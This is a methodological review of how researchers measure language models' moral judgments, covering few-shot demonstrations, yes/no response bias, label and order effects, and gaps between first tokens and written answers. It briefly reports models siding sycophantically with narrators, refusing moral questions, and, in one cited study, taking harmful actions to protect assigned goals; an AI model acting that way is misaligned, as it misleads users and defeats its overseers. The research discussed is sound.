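The model's lead over the human workers is small and partly an artefact of the survey form. Albrecht and colleagues asked the workers to explain their answers and found that 10.9% of the human errors were misclicks. Without those, human accuracy would be about 94.4%. The largest group of errors, 44.2%, came from reasonable but different assumptions about what was happening in a one-sentence story. By contrast, 59% of the model's errors were on scenarios where no human worker had disagreed with the label.

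SimPrompting's gain of two points over ordinary prompting can't be attributed only to the similarity of its examples, because the method also averages over several prompts. If individual prompts were noisy, averaging would help even with randomly chosen examples.

The result with random labels is more informative. Albrecht and colleagues note that the model's 80.3% accuracy in this test is almost as high as the original GPT-3's with correct labels, and conclude that the model relies on the statistics of its training data and does not reason about the prompt. The fairer comparison is with the same model given correct labels, which had an error rate of 7.5%, against 19.7% with random ones. Min and colleagues had found smaller losses on other tasks, so a loss of 12 points suggests that the labels mattered more than usual here. Still, the model was right about 80% of the time even with random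 labels, so most of its judgment must come from training.

### The nearest thing to a few-shot yes-probability

Albrecht and colleagues decided between "wrong" and "not wrong" by taking the five most probable tokens, adding up the probability belonging to each label and normalising the totals. This gives a score between 0 and 1 for "wrong", which is effectively a yes-probability. They report that the five tokens seemed to cover the vast majority of the probability, so the answer mass was probably high.

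These scores varied considerably from one draw of examples to the next, so the program averaged them, but the paper gives no standard deviation. The program drew new examples only for scenarios on which the model was uncertain. A confident score therefore usually came from a single set of examples, and nobody checked whether another set would have changed it.

Despite similar demonstrations and high average accuracy, some of the model's errors in one run had extreme scores. The model gave a 0.98 probability that letting a child see a dangerous tiger at the zoo was wrong, but only a 0.01 probability that running into a burning house with two children was wrong. Other incorrect scores were near 0.5, such as the one for someone who mounted a deer's head as a souvenir.

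Albrecht and colleagues then changed the model's verdicts by rewording the scenarios. GPT-3 accepted pouring hot coffee into a cup, but not "dumping" burning hot coffee into it. It condemned driving home drunk, but not when the driver went extremely slowly and carefully. The rewordings were as effective with SimPrompting as with ordinary demonstrations, so 64 examples of how people use the word "wrong" did not keep tone from changing the model's judgment.

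Ten people rated each version. In 28 of the 30 published rewordings, most of them still agreed with the original label. In one of the exceptions, "I adopted a cat from the animal shelter" became a sentence about wanting the cat and taking it. Only 20% of the raters still thought the act was fine, so GPT-3's verdict changed along with theirs. The researchers wrote these sentences by hand to cause errors, so the results show that such errors are easy to find, but not how common they are in ordinary text.

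The team also tried demonstrations that gave a reason before each verdict. One explained that throwing out a grandparent's laundry is wrong because the grandparent would neither expect nor want it. These demonstrations lowered accuracy on a small test set, and averaging many answers generated this way did no better than using the same examples without reasons. The reasons GPT-3 generated often included facts that weren't in the scenario, which may explain why they didn't help.

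### Why one study left demonstrations out

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) read the yes-probability directly but reported it only for prompts without demonstrations. Their test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short stories about breaking one of three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with someone else's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. The third rule is invented, so a model's training data can't have included people's opinions about it. Human opinion varies widely between stories. Of 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front.

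For GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, the team took the ten most probable tokens, added up the probabilities of "yes" and of "no", ignoring capitalization, and compared the two totals. They also tried putting randomly selected examples in the prompt, but abandoned this because the results depended heavily on chance features of the prompt, such as how closely the last example resembled the test story. The test set was also small, and each story used as an example left one fewer to test. They give no figures for how much the results varied with the prompt, so this is an informal observation, but it agrees with what Albrecht and colleagues saw in their scores.

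Jin and colleagues developed a prompt called MoralCoT, which uses a series of questions about the case instead of examples. The model first answers questions such as what the rule is for and who would be worse off, then gives a final "yes" or "no" with those answers still in its context. The final question therefore comes after moral text that contains no one else's verdicts.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
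|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 59.0% | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1% | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Always answering "no" | 60.8% | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The accuracy column compares the model's answer with the human majority. The other two columns compare its probabilities with the human responses, and lower values are better in both. Cross-entropy is the average log loss.

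MoralCoT made the answers more flexible. In 98.5% of InstructGPT's errors, the model refused an exception that most people would allow, and MoralCoT reduced this share to 67%. But the yes-probabilities got no closer to human opinion on average, and the cross-entropy doubled. A plausible explanation is that after writing several sentences in favour of one answer, the model gives that answer a probability near 1, even when people are divided.

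The cross-entropy of 0.70 in the last row of the table is odd, because a method that gave "no" a probability of 1 would have a far higher one. The figure is almost exactly ln 2, the score for giving "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, so the baseline's probabilities seem to have been close to even. If so, InstructGPT's yes-probability was a worse guide to human opinion than a constant 0.5, although its answers were right more often. GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, did about as well as a constant 0.5.

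The human figures for the 28 pool stories are also flawed. People answered on a four-point scale, and Jin and colleagues converted "definitely not OK" to 0.25. The human value for a story can't fall below 0.25 even if everyone objects, so a model that correctly gave "yes" a probability of 0.05 would have an error of at least 0.20.

### Four demonstrations and Gemma 4

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained the small model Gemma-4 4B to write better moral arguments and compared this training with few-shot prompting. For the few-shot prompts, they put four demonstrations before each question, either chosen at random from similar material or selected to discourage a particular fault. The model reasoned before it answered, and the researchers recorded its written verdicts, not its token probabilities.

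The dilemmas and clear cases come from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. The advice posts come from ELEPHANT, a test of whether models agree too readily with people who ask for personal advice. The researchers kept the sources of their demonstrations out of the test questions.

| Measure | No demonstrations | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas where reversing the options changed the verdict | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
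| Clear cases where reversing the options changed the verdict | 1.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Dilemmas that the model recognised as ambiguous | 16.0% | 30.3% | 22.1% |
| Clear cases called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 103 | 32 |
| Advice posts with indirect replies | 25.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Advice posts where the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Advice posts where the model accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

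Four targeted demonstrations made the verdicts on dilemmas more consistent than the researchers' own training did, which left the model changing its verdict on 6.6% of dilemmas. Random demonstrations also helped with the dilemmas, but they made the model less consistent on clear cases and led it to call 18% of them irresolvable, even though those demonstrations came from clear cases.

Part of the gain in consistency might come from this reluctance to decide. If a model calls a dilemma irresolvable in both orders, its verdict hasn't changed. With random demonstrations, the share of dilemmas that the model recognised as ambiguous rose by 14 points, and the share with a changed verdict fell by 10. That rise is large enough to explain the fall, depending on how the scoring treats such replies. With targeted demonstrations, the rise was only 6 points and the fall was 12, so the rise could explain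 at most half of the fall.

Chance in the sampling is another complication. The model produced its verdicts at a temperature of 0.7, so it could give different answers to exactly the same prompt. Suppose it picks one action with probability p, whatever the order of the options. Two sampled verdicts will then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is 15% when p is 0.92 and 2% when p is 0.99. These values are close to the 14.3% and 2.1% in the table. Demonstrations that only made the model more decisive could therefore produce the whole improvement without removing any preference for the first or second option. In the terms of the previous section, this would be an increase in sharpness. A researcher could separate the two explanations by also running each prompt twice in the same order and comparing the rates of disagreement.

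The results on advice are mixed. Replies became far more direct after both targeted and random demonstrations. ELEPHANT includes each conflict told from both sides, to test whether the model favours the narrator. Targeted demonstrations greatly reduced how often the model agreed with whichever side was speaking, while random ones slightly increased it. This measure needs no judge, so it is fairly solid evidence that the content of moral demonstrations has an effect beyond that of their format.

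The rise in framing acceptance, from 5.2% to 29.0% or 81.4%, is large but much less certain. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict takes its premises from the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. However, the untrained 4B model scored these replies itself. When a larger Gemma model scored the replies to prompts without demonstrations, it found acceptance in 54.3% of them instead of 5.2%. It did not score the replies that followed demonstrations. The size of the increase is therefore unreliable, because the two judges' scores for the starting point differ by a factor of ten. Even the direction needs checking, since a judge might treat short, direct replies differently from long, hedged ones.

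### Scores for three moral theories

Other researchers have used examples to teach models how to score answers. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed "automated parliaments", in which AI delegates represent different moral theories and vote on what a system should do. As a first test, they showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers. Each answer had three scores between 0 and 1 for how well it fit deontology (an ethics of duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The chatbots then gave 20 new answers the same three scores. For comparison, the chatbots also gave each answer a single score without seeing any examples.

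The loss is the sum of squared differences between the model's scores r and the human-picked scores a, over all three theories and 20 answers:

loss = Σ (a − r)²

| Model | One score, no examples | Three scores, 40 examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The average reduction is 57.3%, which Ouwerx and colleagues present as strong evidence that the few-shot evaluators are more aligned with human ethics. The comparison can't support that claim because it changes the number of scores as well as the number of examples, and a single score can't match every theory when they disagree. For example, the test answer that harmless lies are still not acceptable has target scores of 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best single score for it is 0.63, which still adds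 0.45 to the loss. Using the best single score for every answer would still leave a total loss of about 2.8.

That minimum is lower than the loss of all three few-shot models, but the comparison isn't fair because finding the best single score for each answer would take information about the targets that no model had. A simpler and fairer baseline gives every test answer the average scores from the 40 examples, regardless of its content. Those averages are about 0.76 for deontology, 0.53 for utilitarianism and 0.80 for virtue ethics, and using them would produce a loss of about 3.9. ChatGPT's loss was only 2% lower than this, Bard's was 12% lower and Claude's was 23% lower.

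Much of the apparent progress could therefore come from learning which part of the scale the human scorers tended to use. That would be a real but modest effect of the demonstrations. The experiment did not include the obvious test of asking for three scores without any examples. The targets also come from the project's own scoring, so a low loss means agreement with those scorers, who may not represent deontologists or utilitarians in general, let alone human ethics. Since the models wrote out their scores, the experiment has no direct bearing on the probability of "yes".

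### Demonstrations and other text before a question

Any text before a question can change the next-token probabilities. A short story placed before the diary question might lead the model to answer more formally, or to draw on what can happen when people read private letters. Unlike a demonstration, the story contains no verdict for the model to copy, so it can't introduce a majority label or a last label. It also doesn't show how any particular person answers moral questions. Priming sentences can still raise the answer mass, as a later section describes.

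A study that compares a bare question with a few-shot prompt therefore mixes the effect of the verdicts with the effect of having more moral text in the context. A third prompt with the same scenarios but no verdicts would help to separate them. Suppose the diary question has log-odds of 0.69 alone, 0.90 after four scenarios without verdicts, and 1.10 after the same scenarios with verdicts. About half of the rise would then come from the scenarios. The separation isn't perfect, because removing the verdicts also removes the cue to answer in one word, so the researcher would need to check the answer mass in all three conditions.

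The clearest evidence is that moral demonstrations change the form of the answer, since indirect replies almost disappeared in the Gemma experiment. That experiment also gives good evidence that answers to dilemmas become more consistent, though some of this may be decisiveness or a greater readiness to call a dilemma irresolvable. The evidence that a model imitates the person who labelled the examples is less direct. GPT-3 agreed less with the ETHICS labels after examples with random verdicts, and the scores from Claude and Bard were somewhat closer to the targets than a fixed guess would be. Both results are consistent with the models inferring what the labeller would say, but a better understanding of the task could also produce them.

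A more direct test would use two groups of people who disagree, such as strict and lenient judges of white lies. The researcher would write two prompts with the same scenarios, one labelled with each group's verdicts, and balance "yes" and "no" in both. Each prompt would then ask about new cases on which the groups also differ. If the model is imitating the labellers, its yes-probability should move towards the proportion of people in the labelling group who answered "yes".

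## Tests that reword the same moral question

Someone who approves of an act should answer "yes" to "Do you approve of it?" and "no" to "Do you oppose it?". A researcher can ask a language model both questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Like other coherence checks, this one doesn't require agreement on whether the act is right. Scherrer and colleagues' question-form consistency measures how much a model's answers vary between wordings. Reversing the meaning of "yes" can also show whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the act.

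### Stance and response bias

Let p_yes be the probability that the model endorses the act when "yes" means endorsement, and p_no the probability that it endorses the act when "no" does. Then

stance = p_yes + p_no − 1

response bias = p_yes − p_no

The stance runs from −1, for a model that always rejects the act, to +1, for one that always endorses it. The response bias runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

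Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.70 when asked "Do you approve?" of an act and 0.80 when asked "Do you oppose?" it. Its probability of endorsing the act is then 0.70 on the first question and 0.20 on the second, where "no" means endorsement. Its stance is 0.70 + 0.20 − 1 = −0.10, slightly against the act, and its response bias is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Either question alone mostly measures the model's pull towards "yes", so the first would suggest clear approval and the second even clearer opposition.

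These formulas work for both token probabilities and sampled answers, but sampling adds noise. If each probability were estimated from 100 replies, the stance and the bias would both have a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100), or 0.06. This error is small enough to establish the bias of 0.50, but the true stance could easily be zero.

A researcher with token probabilities can also average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. In the example, the average endorsement probability is 0.45. The two log-odds are 0.85 and −1.39, and their average of −0.27 corresponds to a probability of 0.43. The difference is larger with endorsement probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30, where averaging the probabilities gives about 0.65 and averaging the log-odds gives about 0.87. Averaging log-odds is better if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" on every question.

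The test can also help explain the effect of demonstrations. Suppose four demonstrations raise p_yes from 0.70 to 0.85 and lower p_no from 0.20 to 0.10. The stance moves only from −0.10 to −0.05, while the response bias grows from 0.50 to 0.75. The rise in p_yes therefore comes mainly from a greater tendency to say "yes", whatever "yes" means in the question, rather than from stronger approval.

### A lean towards "no"

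In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas, as did GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and the other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. On the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did.

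If every question has the form "Should I do it?", omission bias looks the same as a lean towards "no", because "no" always means inaction. The second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas to tell the two apart. Cheung and colleagues found omission bias again, but also that most models leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas and reversed their advice when the wording changed. A model that leans towards "no" might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", giving opposite advice to two people in the same position.

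People's answers also changed somewhat with the wording, but they didn't lean towards "no" as the models' answers did. The third study, with 491 people, found the same contrast between models and people on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung told 404 Media that the yes-no bias was surprising because people don't have it.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases. The base version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that post-training for chat caused the biases in Llama 3.1, but results from one model family can't establish that it causes them in others.

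It is less clear why the models were biased towards "no". In a question that ends "answer yes or no", the bias could be towards the word itself, the last option or the negative verdict. Any of these would produce the same answers.

### Labels and order in driving dilemmas

Labels can influence moral choices even when neither option is "yes" or "no". *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested models on scenarios based on the Moral Machine, a public survey about whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes fail. In each prompt, the model had to choose between two outcomes, labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto concluded that the models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

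Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with a small Llama 2 chat model and 50,000 scenarios. They excluded about a fifth of the replies because these chose neither case, and the preferences in the rest were virtually identical to Takemoto's. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the model's decisions, often reversing a preference. Swapping the original labels between the two outcomes also made a notable difference.

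They found a flaw in the scenarios too. The characteristics of the people at risk were not evenly distributed between the two labels, so a preference for a label could look like a preference for a kind of person. Suppose a model picks "Case 1" 60% of the time regardless of its content, and "Case 1" spares the older group in 70% of the scenarios. The model will spare the older group in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of scenarios and the younger group in 46%, so it will seem to favour older people although it ignores age.

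With a balanced set of scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several characteristics. Small changes to the prompt could also shift the preferences of every model tested. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld". That seems right for these driving dilemmas, but when a scenario involved no real conflict, the models stayed highly accurate across the prompt variations. Presentation may therefore matter most when the moral reasons are closely balanced.

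### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) tests what makes models favor one answer in a much larger experiment. It uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied verbatim from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered them in 23 configurations, which differ in the model and how much it reasons before answering. Each of the 1.35 million requests was sent in a fresh conversation at a temperature of 1. The results are frequencies of sampled answers, not token probabilities. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet because several Claude configurations refused to answer them.

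In the yes-or-no part, the prompts for each dilemma differ in a single word, "approve" or "oppose". Huang crossed this change with the order of the answers, so that each version of the question appeared both with "yes" first and with "no" first. This gives a response bias for each order, from which two terms follow:

word term = (bias with "yes" first + bias with "no" first) / 2

position term = (bias with "yes" first − bias with "no" first) / 2

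Suppose the bias is −0.60 with "yes" first and −0.20 with "no" first. The word term is −0.40, a pull towards the word "no" in either order. The position term is −0.20, a pull towards whichever answer comes last. Their sum is the −0.60 that a researcher would measure with the usual instruction to "answer yes or no".

The word term still combines two possible causes, because "no" is both a word and a verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels. For example, one prompt tells the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another reverses the letters. Combining both questions, both meanings of the letters and both orders gives eight prompts per dilemma. A researcher can then measure the pull towards a letter, the pull towards a position and the pull towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter expresses it. Huang calls the last of these verdict attachment.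 The table compares three models with little or no reasoning:

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A bias of −0.91 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over the questions about approving and opposing. This bias seems to come mainly from the word "no" itself rather than from a tendency to reject things, because when the answers were letters, the model hardly favoured the letter that meant "no". It did have a bias of about 0.40 towards one of the letters.

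Its figures are less reliable than the others because many of its replies did not fit the decoding rules. The yes-or-no results use only 43% of the planned sets of matching answers, and the letter results cover 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Even so, a word term of −0.70 is too large to dismiss as noise.

GPT-5.6 Luna has the opposite pattern. It looks almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but when letters stood for the answers, it chose the letter that meant "yes" about 71% of the time. A model with consistent judgments would do so half the time, because endorsing an act requires "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Huang found a bias toward "yes" for all five pairs of labels and at all three levels of reasoning, with values between +0.16 and +0.42.

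### Why Luna's bias stayed hidden

In an ordinary yes-or-no question, a pull towards the affirmative verdict and a pull towards the word "no" would cancel out. If Luna had a verdict attachment of +0.42 and a pull of −0.45 towards the word "no", its word term would be −0.03, which is the value Huang measured.

As a rough check, another of Huang's experiments reworded the whole question rather than a single word. It followed the style of Cheung and colleagues, so that "yes" meant one course of action in one version and the opposite course in the other. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. The word term minus the verdict attachment was −0.45 before the change and −0.42 after it, which fits a nearly constant pull towards the word "no". This explanation is tentative because, with one other pair of answer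 words, Luna's pull had the opposite sign to that of the Claude models.

The experiment also shows that Luna's +0.42 depends on how the researcher reverses the question. But the Claude models' bias towards the word "no" grew when Huang recast the questions, from −0.70 to −0.85 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.40 to −0.58 for Haiku 4.5. The bias that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 therefore persists in some newer models.

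Huang's paper changed its conclusion on verdict attachment. The abstract of the first version reported that attachment was approximately zero for every frontier model. The revised version reports +0.42 for Luna and the largest attachments in the newest models tested. Much of the change comes from the choice of models. The first version did not include Luna or GPT-5.4 mini, which reaches +0.32. GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models were in both versions, and their attachments with letters are still no larger than about 0.10.

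### Effects of reasoning

Reasoning before the answer usually reduces the largest biases. The response bias of Sonnet 4.5 moved 0.70 closer to zero, and those of Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.3. But reasoning doesn't affect every part of the bias equally. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting reduced the position term from −0.13 to −0.02 without clearly changing the word term. Luna's response bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three settings, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, a change that checking only the yes-or-no questions would have missed.

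More reasoning can also increase the bias. GPT-5.4 mini's bias was +0.01 with no reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Models don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of requests, so Huang recommends reporting the reasoning that took place along with the effort setting.

### A graded scale as a check

To help interpret the yes-or-no results, Huang also measured what the models favour by asking them to rate how acceptable each action was, which requires neither "yes" nor "no". The 24 versions of the rating question varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), whether "totally acceptable" was at the top or the bottom, the wording (acceptable, right or something one should do), and whether the question was about the action or its alternative. Huang converted all the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1 and averaged them to get a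 graded stance.

The ratings were fairly consistent across wordings and varied much less than the yes-or-no answers did. After a correction for sampling noise, the typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while ratings across the dilemmas covered a range of at least 1.35. However, reversing the ends of the scale shifted some ratings.

Asking the same question many times would not have revealed most of this variation. In the median configuration, differences between repeated answers to one version accounted for about 10% of the variance across versions. In 40% of the cases with repeated requests, the model gave the same rating every time, even at a temperature of 1. A hundred samples of one wording can therefore give a very small standard error even when the wording itself introduces a large error.

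Huang also asked the models what they would do and let them answer in their own words. Two other language models judged which course of action the model had chosen in each reply. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and never assigned a reply to opposite courses. The correlation across dilemmas between these decisions and the graded stance, computed within each configuration, had a median of 0.87. The yes-or-no stance, averaged over both questions and both orders, agreed with the graded stance as well as these decisions did.

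A correlation of 0.87 is good evidence that the measures put the dilemmas in a similar order. An error that raised every rating by the same amount would not change the correlation, so it is weaker evidence for the exact value of any one stance. The comparison covers 21 of the 23 configurations.

### Small biases and decided cases

Oh and Demberg's results suggested that presentation matters less when a model clearly favours one side. Huang describes this with a curve that links the graded stance θ to the yes-or-no answers:

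p_yes = σ((θ + m) / s)

p_no = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns log-odds into a probability. The quantity m measures the model's susceptibility to a particular bias, such as a tendency to favour one word. The quantity s measures how gradually the model's answers change as θ moves from rejection to endorsement, so a small s means they switch abruptly.

If a model with m = −0.2 and s = 0.2 is undecided on a dilemma (θ = 0), p_yes is 0.27 and p_no is 0.73, which gives a response bias of −0.46. If the same model strongly endorses an act (θ = 0.8), p_yes is 0.95 and p_no is 0.99, and the bias is only −0.04. The susceptibility and the shift in log-odds (m / s = −1) are the same in both cases. A very susceptible model can therefore look unbiased on a set of clear-cut questions.

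Gemini 3 Flash may be such a model. Its biases are close to zero on average, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were near the point where it was undecided. In the fitted curve, the small average results from two larger pulls in opposite directions, one towards the word "no" and one towards the first answer. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 dilemmas near that point and still had almost no word bias (m = −0.03, interval −0.12 to 0.09). Huang calls this genuine robustness. That description fits its yes-or-no answers, but the same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when the answers were letters.

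To test the curve, Huang fitted it to Haiku 4.5's answers on the original dilemmas and predicted the average biases on ten new ones. The predicted word term was −0.44, and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position term was −0.37, and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for the position term. For position, the old average would have been a more accurate prediction than the curve's. The curve is a plausible account of why the bias varies between sets of questions, but it isn't precise enough to correct the answer to a single question asked in only one form.

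### Whether "approve" and "oppose" are opposites

The coherence test assumes that a model that doesn't approve of an act must oppose it. A neutral person could reasonably answer "no" to both questions, and the formula would count this as response bias. Some of the apparent bias towards "no" could therefore be neutrality.

Huang offers several reasons to doubt this. One is that the models chose a course of action in 97.5% of their free-text replies. That is weak evidence, because prompts such as "You must decide" require a choice, and a neutral person would also pick something when told to.

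The results with letters are more persuasive. A neutral model should choose the letter that means "no" for both questions, so its verdict attachment should be negative. Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04 with A and B, and −0.13 with the numerals 1 and 2, far smaller than its word term of −0.70. Neutrality also doesn't explain the difference between models, since Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4 mini on 17, but only Sonnet 4.5 had a strong pull towards "no".

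A researcher can avoid some of the problem by asking about two mutually exclusive actions, such as reporting the colleague and keeping quiet. If there is no other option, answering "no" to both is not sensible. But the longer rewording changes more of the text, so it is harder to tell which change caused a difference.

### A consistent stance that other models reject

These tests can measure how much of an answer comes from a word, a position or a label, but not whether the remaining stance is right or whether people would share it. For example, Gemini 3 Flash gave the sacrificial action in a dilemma about Rwanda a graded stance of +0.99, with a spread of only 0.01 between versions, while the average for the frontier models was −0.67. Huang read a sample of Gemini's replies and found no misreadings of the scale. The replies gave arguments for the action and then a high rating, and Gemini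 also chose the action in free text. Its explanations gave more weight to the consequences, while those of the other models gave more weight to a moral rule against the action.

Both positions are coherent, so the rewording tests give no reason to prefer either. People were more divided than the models. About 40% of participants in the data from Cheung and colleagues chose the action, which corresponds to a stance of −0.19.

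## Comparing the token with the model's other answers

Besides rewording the question about an act, researchers can keep the question the same and compare the first token with the model's other outputs, such as the rest of its reply, a probability it writes out, or its answer after reasoning. If the yes-probability measures a judgment, these outputs should mostly agree with it.

### The first token and the written answer

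Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its full reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models on 414 multiple-choice survey questions about public issues. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest.

Many replies began with a word such as "Sure" or refused to answer, so the answer letters had little probability as the first token. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the survey questions. In a separate exam, it refused every question on moral scenarios, although its first-token probabilities could still be read as an answer to each one.

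One prompt demonstrated the format with an example containing the placeholders "Question 1" and "Option 1" and the answer "C". With this prompt, "C" was the most probable letter in the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt just told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so an example without any content had shifted the first token much more than the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that few-shot templates are generally unsuitable for opinion questions, which have no correct answer to demonstrate. Their test supports this for a single example with a fixed letter, but not for a balanced set of examples.

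They also shuffled the options ten times. The written answers changed less than the first-token choices in five of the six models, but a model that refuses in every order will look perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were more robust than first-token choices where the two disagreed, and about equally robust where they agreed.

A strict answer format removes much of the mismatch. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that token probabilities closely agreed with sampled decisions when the prompt required a compact answer. The action the model then took matched its answer token in nearly every reply.

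Without such a format, a very high first-token probability may reflect only how the model usually words the start of an answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, but forcing it to start with a much less probable token hardly changed how often it reached the right answer.

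### Yes-or-no openings in six languages

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) make the most thorough comparison for moral questions in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used 85 published moral vignettes and 20 new stories, ranging from acceptable acts to clear violations. They tested up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French.

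The questions took four forms: plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), with both terms ("wrong or right?"), and with "or not?" at the end. The model had to reply with a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict, a sentence starting with "yes" or "no", or a letter that stood for a complete statement. Each question also had a version with the opposite term, such as "right" instead of "wrong".

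Huang and colleagues then read the same replies in two ways. They interpreted the opening word with a fixed rule, and they used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge what the whole sentence asserted. The study took the opening words from sampled replies and did not measure token probabilities, but a yes-probability depends on the same words having the same meaning.

Each story's score is the share of replies that asserted a given statement, such as that the act was wrong, averaged over the two opposite wordings. A model's scores for all the stories in one language make up its profile. The table compares the two readings of replies that began with "yes" or "no". The first two rows are medians over the 48 combinations of model and language, and the last is a mean.

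| Opening word against full sentence | Plain question | Negative question |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between profiles | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Average difference in a story's score | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Replies on which the readings conflict | 3.3% | 31.3% |

The models' judgments hardly changed after a negative question. Profiles from the sentences after the opening "yes" or "no" correlated at 0.94 with profiles from free sentences about the same stories. But the relation between the opening word and the sentence did change, and in some combinations of model and language their profiles correlated negatively.

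A model judged the sentences, so some of the conflicts could be its mistakes. In a sample of the conflicts, three stronger judging set-ups confirmed the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of cases after negative questions, but in only about half after plain questions. The true rate of conflict for plain questions may therefore be closer to 2%. Human readers agreed with the original judge on 95.5% of 400 replies in four languages, but nobody checked the Korean or French replies by hand.

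### Why "yes" can mean opposite things

Suppose someone disapproves of what Elsa did, and a friend asks, "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" English speakers who disapprove might answer either "No, I don't agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't agree." The "no" rejects agreeing, while the "yes" confirms the negative statement in the question. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") normally confirms the negative statement, and German and French have words for rejecting it, *doch* and *si*.

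The fixed rule assumed that "yes" affirms the term in the question, so "yes" to "Do you not agree?" counted as agreement. This table shows how often the models' opening words followed that rule, judging by the sentences that came after them:

| Type of negative question | English | Chinese | German | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 96% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
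| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 21% | 58% | – | 41% | 91% |
| "Do you not agree?" | 22% | 47% | 59% | 42% | 42% | 78% |

A model might disapprove of an act in all 100 replies but start only 22 of them with "No", as the rule requires, and the other 78 with "Yes". A researcher who looks only at the first word will report a yes-probability of 0.78 and wrongly conclude that the model approves. Collecting more samples would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

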